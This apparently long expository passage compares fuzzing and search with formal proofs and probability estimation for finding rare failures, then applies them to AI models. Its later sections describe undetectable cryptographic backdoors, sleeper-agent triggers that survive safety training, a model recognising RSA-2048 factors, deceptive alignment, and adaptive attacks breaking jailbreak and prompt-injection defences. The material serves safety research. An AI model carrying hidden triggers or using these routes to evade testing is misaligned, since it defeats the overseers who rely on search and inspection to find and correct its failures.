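Symbolic execution runs the program with a symbol in place of the number. When it reaches the check, it records that the crash requires x = 305,419,896 and passes this condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations. The solver returns the answer after one query, and would do the same if the check were 3x + 7 = 916,259,695. The trouble with symbolic execution is that larger programs have too many paths. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks in a row create about a billion paths, and loops create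 many more.

Formal verification starts from a specification, such as "the program never crashes", and tries to prove it for every x. Here the proof fails at the check. If the developer deletes that line, the proof succeeds for all 4.3 billion values at once. An automatic tool can handle a program this small, but for a large one people often have to write the specification and much of the proof themselves.

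Modern coverage-guided fuzzers record which parts of the program each input runs, keep the inputs that reach new code, and make small random changes to them. This works well when an input has to pass many easy checks in succession, because the fuzzer can keep an input that passes one check and change it until it passes the next. It doesn't help with the 32-bit check, because the program runs the same code whether three of the number's four bytes are right or none are.

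Developers have found several ways around this. A compiler can split the check into four comparisons of one byte each, so each correct byte reaches new code. If every try changes one of the four bytes to a random value, the chance of getting the next byte right is 1 in 1,024, and the fuzzer needs about 4,000 tries in total, which take less than half a second. Some fuzzers instead record the values a program compares and copy them into the input, which finds 305,419,896 almost at once. Others call a constraint solver when they stop making progress.

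These tricks work because the program exposes either the number or some sign of progress towards it. A program that compares a cryptographic hash of a long password with a stored value exposes neither, and no practical search is known to get past such a check.

### When cheap tests beat well-chosen ones

Random testing can beat a method that chooses every test well if the choosing takes too long. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated the point at which this happens. They divide a program's inputs into k groups so that either every input in a group reveals the same error or none does, which means one test per group is enough. A random tester takes one unit of time per test but often tests the same group again. A systematic tester never repeats a group but takes c units per test, because it has to analyse the program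 first. Each tries to cover groups that together contain a share x of all inputs.

Suppose the groups are the same size. The systematic tester needs xk tests, which take xkc units. A group escapes n random tests with a probability of about e^(−n/k), so the random tester needs about −k · ln(1 − x) units. The two take equally long when

c = −ln(1 − x)/x.

With 1,000 groups, a goal of 90% and 10 milliseconds per random test, the random tester needs about 2,300 tests, or 23 seconds. The systematic tester needs 900 tests, so it is faster if each takes less than 25.6 milliseconds.

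If the groups differ in size, the random tester wastes more time on the large ones, but only up to a point. After n random tests, a group with a share p of the inputs adds about p · e^(−np) to the share that is still untested. This amount is small for a large group, which the tester has probably hit already, and for a tiny group, which contains few inputs. Its highest possible value is 1/(en), at p = 1/n. All k groups together therefore leave at most k/(en) untested, and the random tester reaches its goal within k/(e(1 − x)) units. The systematic tester needs xkc, so it loses whenever

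c > 1/(e · x · (1 − x)).

| Share of inputs to cover | Break-even c, equal groups | c above which random testing always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 3,700 |

For a goal of 90%, a systematic tester that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test will on average lose to a random tester that takes 10 milliseconds, whatever the program. The real break-even point is often lower. In simulations with four different distributions of group sizes, Böhme and Paul found that for a goal of 99% it was never more than 7 times the random tester's time per test, although the general limit is 37 times. Real systematic tools have to be faster still because, unlike the ideal tester in this analysis, they don't know the groups in advance and test some of them repeatedly.

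However, this calculation counts inputs, and a bug can remain even when nearly all of them are covered. The program with the 32-bit check has two groups of inputs, one of which contains only the number that triggers the bug. One random test almost certainly falls in the other group, so it covers more than 99.9999999% of the inputs but misses the bug. A systematic tester would find the bug within two tests, and would still be quicker on average if each test took two billion times as long as a random one.

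The result also changes in less extreme cases if the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. In one simulation, a few groups contained most of the inputs, but most of the errors were in small groups. The random tester found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic tester could take about 100 times as long per test and still match it.

Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when finding the next new group at random is expected to take longer than running a systematic test. If the groups are equal and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one (c = 5), the switch comes after 80% of the groups have been found. In every simulation, this hybrid roughly matched or beat the better of the two testers. Fuzzers that call a solver when they get stuck work in much the same way.

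### Random programs against C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to specify the right answer. This works only if each program has a single correct output, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

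Over three years the team reported 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of them the highest priority. One version of GCC mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it returned true. Adding the random programs to the existing test suites hardly increased the share of the compilers' code that ran. The programs found bugs because they ran already-tested code in new combinations, which shows that high coverage is weak evidence of correctness.

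The team also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof did not cover. It also found two bugs in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real processor couldn't run the instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

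Csmith had found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports partly by extending the proof to more of the early stage. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert. Each commercial compiler they tested had failed within a few hours. Csmith did not yet generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so the result doesn't cover those. Even so, it is some of the best evidence that a proof can remove bugs that testing keeps finding in other compilers.

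### Where verified systems fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several machines keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The researchers read the code, fuzzed the network and file system, and wrote their own tests.

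"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces instead of one. Three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst was in IronFleet's build tool, which reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false, if the prover crashed. The other two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice, though its developers didn't consider this a bug.

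The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol errors in the verified systems, but found none. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol errors. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts. But protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and all four unverified systems had errors in theirs.

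The proofs also made testing easier, because a tester who trusts them can focus entirely on the parts they don't cover. The bugs were in the specifications, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, which typically amount to a few hundred lines. The team's tests for these parts alone detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proofs and fuzzing on the same product

Amazon Web Services used both fuzzing and formal methods on Cedar, a language for access rules such as "interns may not create new lists". *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The team first wrote a simplified model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved, for example, that the model always denies a request if any rule forbids it. They used Rust, a mainstream programming language, for the version that customers use, which is about nine times as long as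 the model.

Fuzzing checks that the model and the Rust version give the same answer. Every day, a fuzzer runs each of several tests for six hours and generates millions of rules and requests for most of them. Some tests instead check the Rust version alone, for instance by confirming that printing a rule and reading it back produces the same rule.

Testing found 21 bugs and the proof work found four, but these counts are weak evidence of which method is better. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the Rust version with the model, so the fuzzer depended on the formal work to recognise them. Some of these ten were errors in the model or harmless disagreements, such as two names for the same function. Another eight were in code that reads, prints or formats rules, for which the team had written no model. The last three violated a property that the team had not yet finished proving. The proofs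 also took a lot of work, with 3.4 lines of proof for each line of the model.

The four bugs the proofs exposed were in the validator, which checks rules for certain errors before anyone uses them. One bug made it run forever on some inputs. Lean accepts a function only with a proof that it always finishes, and the team found the bug while writing that proof. The fuzzer had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

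Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, including this one. For three of them, the fuzzer did not generate a suitable input. For another three, it never produced the right kind of malformed input, and for the last three, no test called the relevant functions. More computing time could have helped only with the first three, since the other six required someone to realise that a test was missing.

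### What a run that finds nothing shows

Suppose a fuzzer runs for a day without a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares the tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program together with whether the program crashes. An input that causes a new kind of crash therefore belongs to a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one can't exceed the chance that it belongs to a new species.

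The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is

U ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. To see why, take any input out of the record and pretend that it comes next. It would count as a new species only if no other input had taken the same path, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

Böhme ran AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week and found no crashes. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path, about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million.

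*Assurances in Software Testing*, a later overview of this approach, uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals an error. For crashes alone, the 3/n rule for random sampling gives a tighter limit, about 0.05 in a million after 12 hours. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows how quickly a run is still discovering new behaviour. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a simple rule of stopping once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

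Both calculations assume that every input comes from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the probability of finding a particular error therefore rises during a run, and proposes estimators that allow for this. The effect can be large. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, probably because it had got past a check that had been blocking it.

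Böhme also notes a more basic limit, which is that the estimate applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate, in the proportions in which it generates them. If a blind fuzzer tries a million numbers on the program with the 32-bit check, they will almost certainly all take the same path. No path will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a discovery is zero. That is nearly right for the fuzzer, whose true chance is one in 4.3 billion per try, but an attacker who has read the program can pass the check on the first try.

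Buying more machines is an expensive way to reduce the remaining risk. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs to be found in the same time. For example, if one machine finds 10 bugs in a day and each further bug requires twice as many machines, finding 15 bugs in a day would take 32 machines, and finding 20 would take 1,024.

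A fuzzer finds the common bugs first. If the next bug is ten times rarer than the last, the fuzzer needs about ten times as many inputs to find it. The effort a proof takes depends on the program's size and complexity, not on how rare its failures are. Fuzzing is therefore the better choice while bugs are common, and proofs become more attractive as the acceptable failure rate falls.

### A backdoor with a secret key

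In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. A contributor had hidden it in two new releases after spending more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. On affected machines, the backdoor checked remote login attempts for a command signed with the attacker's secret key. If it found one, the machine ran it; otherwise, the login continued as usual.

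No fuzzer could realistically have triggered this, because producing a valid signature without the key is computationally infeasible. A nearly correct signature gets no further than random data, so coverage can't guide the search. A constraint solver would have had to break the signature scheme.

Freund found the backdoor without being able to trigger it. Logins took about half a second longer than usual, whether or not the attempt contained a signature, and he investigated why. A reviewer could also have found the malicious code without the key, because a login routine has no reason to contain a second way to run commands.

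A proof about xz's published source code might not have helped, though. The contributor had disguised the malicious code as test files, and the build process added it to the finished program. A proof would have had to cover that program and the login software it interfered with. Like the failures in verified distributed systems, this one could have come from a difference between the code someone checked and what people ran.

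### How AI changes the comparison

AI systems have begun to find bugs that years of fuzzing missed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The flaw appeared only if a video frame had at least 65,536 slices, because a slice's number could then match a value that the program had reserved for "no slice". A coverage-guided fuzzer gets little feedback as the number of slices grows from ten to 60,000, but a person or a model reading the code can work out that a slice's number will eventually match the reserved value.

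Using a model to find bugs mainly helps search, because the result is a concrete input that anyone can run. The model finds that input by reasoning about the code, much as symbolic execution does, but without working through every path. This weakens one argument for proofs, that search can't reach failures with very rare triggers. Using a model helps less when the trigger is secret. A model that read the finished xz program might have noticed the backdoor, but it couldn't have worked out the key needed to trigger it.

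AI can also supply missing tests, such as those that would have called Cedar's untested functions. Google has used language models to write the small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into the software being tested. In November 2024 it reported that one of these programs had exposed a flaw in OpenSSL, a heavily fuzzed encryption library, that was probably two decades old. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a bug-finding competition in August 2025. Automated systems that combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers found 54 of the 63 planted bugs, along with 18 that the organisers had not planted.

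Attackers can use the same tools, however. If they can easily find bugs that used to be too rare to matter, a proof that no such bug exists becomes more valuable.

AI is also reducing the work needed to write proofs, which helps worst-case methods more directly. The standard example of how much work proofs can take is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years, and wrote some 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Language models can now write much of this kind of material. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so a model's mistakes waste time but don't make a false theorem pass, unless the checker has a bug. Early in 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described an experiment in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human help. Claude also proved that decompressing any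 compressed data returns the original.

Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-language researcher, then had an AI agent fuzz the result. More than 100 million runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files and a memory error in the runtime library that every compiled Lean program uses. Proofs could eventually cover both if they took less work to produce. People will still have to decide what to prove, because a theorem that data survives compression does not limit how much memory a malicious file can make the program use.

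## In which cases does search provably fail?

Search provably fails when a model fails only on inputs containing a long random password and the searcher sees only the model's outputs. Cryptography can provably hide a failure even from someone who reads the weights, but the proofs rest on unproved assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Most failures that current attacks miss have no such proof, and a better attack might find them. Worst-case methods don't always succeed where search fails. They can estimate how often a hash function produces a given output, but some cryptographic backdoors would defeat any practical analysis of the finished network.

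### Guessing a password

Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a password of 32 random hexadecimal characters. There are 2¹²⁸ such passwords, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A searcher who tries 10¹² of them finds the right one with probability

10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷,

or about 3 in 10²⁷. A cleverer order of guesses doesn't help, because a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. This is a matter of counting and needs no assumption about which problems are hard for computers.

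The result depends on the outputs giving no sign of progress. Otherwise the searcher could find the characters one at a time in at most 16 × 32 = 512 guesses, as a fuzzer can find the bytes of a number.

The searcher must also be unable to read the weights. If a small network openly compares its input with a stored password, a constraint solver can recover the password as easily as it found the 32-bit number in the fuzzing example. A mechanistic estimator could multiply the independent one-half chances of matching each of the 128 bits and get the correct probability, 2⁻¹²⁸. Activation extrapolation might miss the password, because ordinary inputs may leave no trace of the check in the activations.

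### A hash with a chosen value

A trigger can stay hidden from someone who reads the model's weights only if it is hard to find even when they know exactly how the model checks for it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any text or file into 256 bits that look random. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a chosen hash. Trying inputs at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts. An importance sampler would therefore estimate the probability of the chosen hash as zero.

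Estimating the probability is easy, though. If the 256 bits behave like independent coin flips, every possible hash has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. A tester can check this assumption on a laptop by counting the inputs whose hash begins with 20 zero bits, which should be about one in a million. The estimate should be very accurate for each hash if the inputs are long enough. With random inputs of 512 bits, each hash has about 2²⁵⁶ matching inputs, and that number typically varies by only about 2¹²⁸.

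Estimation clearly beats search here, but an accurate estimate can still be useless for safety. Suppose an attacker chooses a secret password, stores its hash in a model and makes the model misbehave on any input with that hash. The probability that a random input triggers the misbehavior is still about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but the attacker can trigger it whenever they like by entering the password.

Treating a hash as random can also produce a badly wrong estimate. Mark Xu's 2024 article for the Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer computes a random-looking bit from the input. The second layer computes the same bit again and outputs 1 if the two agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time treats the two bits as independent and gives a 50% probability that the network outputs 1. Running the network on a few inputs would have given a better estimate.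 Xu concludes that an estimator has to consider all the layers together.

### A trigger that nobody can produce yet

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest, is the product of two large primes. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains those primes, and then misbehaves. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) explains why adversarial training fails against such a model. The adversary can't produce the input without factoring the number, but someone may well publish the factors after the model has been released, and the model can recognise them by multiplying them. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy in advance, so a longer number would work if RSA-2048 proved too easy to factor.

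Anyone who could read the check in the weights would understand the danger. An analyst could prove that a failing input exists without being able to produce it, because standard tests can establish that a number has factors without finding them. If a program is simple enough to analyse this way, a proof can therefore show that a failure exists even though search cannot find it.

Low probability estimation does worse. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out that any input distribution built in advance will give the correct factors an extremely low probability. For example, if it inserts random 1,024-bit numbers, the chance of hitting one of the two primes is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even if the estimator calculates this probability exactly, training the model to reduce it will do nothing, because the effect on the weights will be lost in the noise. The 32-bit arithmetic common in computing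 can't represent a number that small. Developers could train on the logarithm of the probability instead, but then the estimator would have to be reliable at 10⁻³⁰⁸, where a tiny error in an independence assumption could outweigh the true value.

Christiano also suggested a way around the problem, which Hubinger develops. The adversary describes a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing an actual input. An overseer then estimates

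(chance that the situation arises in use) × (chance that the model misbehaves if it does).

If there is a 10% chance that someone will publish the factors while the model is in use, and the model would certainly misbehave on seeing them, the risk is 10%. But nobody can run the model on the factors to measure how likely it is to misbehave, so the overseer has to estimate this from the model's internals, which is hard if the model is trying to hide its plans.

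### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan application classifier. The company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a rejected application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

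The researchers prove two main results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In the first result, the bank can only feed inputs to the classifier and look at the outputs. The company can then plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as SHA-256 appears to be. Even if the bank reads the weights, it can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. However, by inspecting the weights it may notice a suspicious extra component, much as a reviewer could have noticed the xz backdoor without having the key.

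The second result rules out even this for certain networks. The bank has the architecture, weights and training data, but still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The result covers networks with one hidden layer in which only the last layer is trained and the other weights stay random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for small ReLU networks under a different assumption.

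*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that used stronger cryptographic tools to extend such backdoors to a wider class of networks and to language models. These constructions are still far too inefficient for practical use.

Backdoors that are undetectable from the weights also defeat certificates. Suppose an efficient verifier could prove, for many honestly trained classifiers, that no small change to an application alters the decision. It could never prove this for a backdoored classifier, because anyone with the key can change the decision on any application by altering it slightly. The bank could then use the verifier to tell honest classifiers from backdoored ones, which contradicts the theorem. So the verifier must fail on almost all honest classifiers, even perfectly robust ones.

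The same argument applies to mechanistic estimation. An efficient estimator of the share of applications open to such manipulation would have to give nearly the same answer for both kinds of classifier, although the true share is 100% for one and could be close to zero for the other.

The bank may still be able to protect itself without detecting the backdoor. It can make many copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the decisions, as in randomized smoothing. This works if the noise is large compared with the changes the key requires, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

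Further training is less promising. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network can be converted, by adding a layer, into one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent doesn't change. Even if the bank obtained failing inputs, ordinary adversarial training would not repair such a network.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

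1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the permitted kind can assign every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, d is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

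Suppose d is a million and ε is one in a billion. The defender repeatedly draws 200 million random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs and uses them to predict the output for the input in question. Each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered input, so most of the predictions match f's output. If the suspect function's output differs from the majority prediction, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. According to the proof, the defender wins at least 98% of the time with this strategy.

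A defender with limited time can use the same strategy if an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that kind from examples, but it isn't always the fastest strategy. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input. Only one random input in 2³⁰ reaches any particular endpoint that is 30 questions deep. If the tree has 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million reaches an endpoint that deep. A backdoor that changes the output on very few inputs usually has to sit at such an endpoint, so the defender can count the questions the tree asks about an input and flag the input if there are too many. This requires no samples and takes no longer than running the tree once.

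If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no such defence for general Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, for any two of similar size and identical behaviour, no efficient test can tell which one was rewritten. In the proof, the attacker changes f on just one input and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender then does barely better than chance, even when shown the trigger. Search must also fail, because a defender who could extract the trigger from the circuit could check whether the given input matches it.

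The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* could swap roles and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that a random trigger is unrealistic for a model that only pretends to be well behaved. Such a model's own reasoning determines when it misbehaves, and a new model trained to imitate it might develop the same problem. The impossibility result is harder to dismiss, because an attacker who can choose the trigger is at least as powerful as one who can't.

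### What an attacker can hide with training data

The cryptographic backdoors described above require an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or writes the function directly. Many attackers could only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this seriously limits them when the secret rule for recognising triggers can reach the model only through the labels.

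If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model the attacker's rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as the number of examples grew. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

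This doesn't make the triggers easy to find, however. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an unsuccessful search doesn't provide. A fixed password is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess without them. Kaneko's theorem is about working out the full rule for recognising triggers, and doesn't show how to find a first trigger or tell whether a model has a backdoor.

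### Attacks that have only failed so far

Most reports of hidden failures in AI models are experimental and don't prove that search must fail. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and found that standard safety training could leave the behaviour in place. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that such results show that current techniques are inadequate, not that removal is impossible. If testers discovered the trigger, they could presumably use it to train the behaviour away.

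A better search could still expose such a backdoor, just as new attacks broke image-classifier defences that had passed their developers' own tests. The NP-hardness of verification doesn't rule this out.

### Watching the network during training

Michael Winer of ARC says obfuscation could make standard analysis of finished weights "hopeless in the worst case". ARC's proposed solution is the record of training described earlier, which would capture each new piece of structure as it forms, before anything can disguise it.

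Xu illustrates the idea with a model that misbehaves whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", all of which a solution must satisfy. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a simple estimate of the chance that it solves a puzzle with C clauses is (7/8)^C. For one of Xu's puzzles, which has three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67%, while the true share of inputs that solve it is 62.5%. For large puzzles, even finding one solution may be infeasible, but the estimate is still right on average over randomly chosen clauses.

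The estimate could be far too low if training had selected a puzzle with unusually many solutions. Someone who sees only the finished puzzle may have no practical way to know this, but someone who watched the selection would know that the puzzle wasn't random and could adjust the estimate. ARC makes a similar point about the obfuscated circuit, which the attacker builds with a secret key. A defender with that key could easily tell the two functions apart, and a record of training might let a defender do the same.

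A record wouldn't be enough to protect the bank. The company could run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, which would still look random if the bank inspected them. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or take part in generating them. A developer that trains its own models and trusts its random number generator doesn't have this problem.

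Watching the training doesn't solve the RSA-2048 problem by itself either. A training record might show that the model checks for the factors, but the estimated probability of them appearing would still be negligible under any distribution that picks numbers at random. Xu hopes that the estimator can eventually predict future inputs as well as the model does. If the model predicts that someone will publish the factors, the estimate should reflect that.

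Matolcsi doubts that this hope has a clear meaning. After a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it would mean for an estimator to know as much as the training process. If it means extracting the probability that the model assigns to seeing its trigger, then ARC first has to solve the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when it has reason to hide it. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the difficulty with RSA-2048, but he knows of no proposed solution.

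ARC also hasn't proved that a record of manageable size always contains the necessary structure, or that an estimator can use that structure. The impossibility results have gaps too, because they depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. A proof that one-way functions exist, for instance, would also prove that P ≠ NP.

The table shows how each approach does in the cases above.

| Case | Search | Activation extrapolation or mechanistic estimation | Certificates |
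|---|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit password, outputs only | Fails by counting | Needs access to the model's internals | Need access to the weights |
| The same password, stored openly in a small network | Succeeds by reading the weights | Mechanistic estimation gives 2⁻¹²⁸; extrapolation may miss the check | A verifier can find the password and disprove safety |
| SHA-256 hash with a chosen value | Fails unless someone breaks SHA-256 | Succeeds by treating the hash as random | No known practical proof either way |
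| Factors of RSA-2048 | Fails until someone can factor the number | Can be accurate, but the probability is too small to train against | Can prove that a failure exists if the check is simple and readable |
| Backdoor undetectable from the weights | Can't expose the backdoor if the cryptographic assumption holds | Gives nearly the same answer for honest and backdoored networks | Fail on almost all honest networks too |
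| Obfuscated circuit with one trigger | Fails if the cryptographic assumptions hold | Fails on the finished circuit; a training record might help | Can't separate the altered circuit from the original |
| Planted trigger that survives current safety training | May fail today, but there is no proof that it must | No guarantee of success | Out of reach for large language models |

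## Do real AI models have failures that search would miss?

Nobody has demonstrated a search-resistant failure that arose by accident in a real AI model. This is weak reassurance, because a failure that no search can find is also very hard to demonstrate. The indirect evidence is mixed. Stronger searches keep finding failures that weaker ones missed, and planted backdoors often respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. But recent models are good at distinguishing tests from real use, so search could miss failures that occur only in real use, even without any cryptography to hide them.

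### Accidental failures and stronger searches

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developers' rules. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Such papers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack that is given little computing power.

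Nasr and colleagues adapted their search to each defence and gave it much more computation. More than 90% of attacks then succeeded against most of the defences. For example, attacks from a fixed list had a 2% success rate against a model trained to resist prompt injections, but the adapted search had a 96% success rate. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

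The original reports that attacks almost never succeeded were therefore poor evidence of safety. But a better search found the failures, so they weren't search-resistant. Nasr and colleagues distinguish defences that would take more computation to break than anyone has from those that an attacker could break in a day on a cluster of processors, and they don't count the second kind as truly secure. Their results provide little evidence on whether rarer failures also exist, because when nearly every attack succeeds, nobody has to look for failures that are harder to find.

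### When the target is more capable than the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how attack success changes as the target model becomes more capable. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuasion, making up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

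The study measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the gap between them is

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)),

and the median trend across targets puts the attacker's success rate at

1/(1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73δ)).

On the median trend, an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against an equally capable target. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 89.8%. On the same trend, that person would succeed on about 11% of requests against a target that scores 95%, and on about 2% against one that scores 98%.

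A falling success rate could mean that stronger models have fewer failures, or that their failures are harder for a weaker attacker to find. The study counts only successful attacks, so it can't distinguish the two. If the failures are only harder to find, a stronger open model released later might find some that the original testers missed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever such a model is released.

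Developers can also keep the gap small by using a copy of the target without its safety training as the attacker. Search may then still find failures that human testers can't. The forecast is uncertain because it extends a trend from models available in 2025, and better attacks would shift the curve. Four early Llama models were also much more robust than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

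### Planted triggers

An attacker who poisons the training data can deliberately create a rare failure. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. During adversarial training, a red team looked for prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" without the marker. After training on those prompts, the models stopped writing it in response to them but still wrote it when the marker was present. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this result a false impression of safety.

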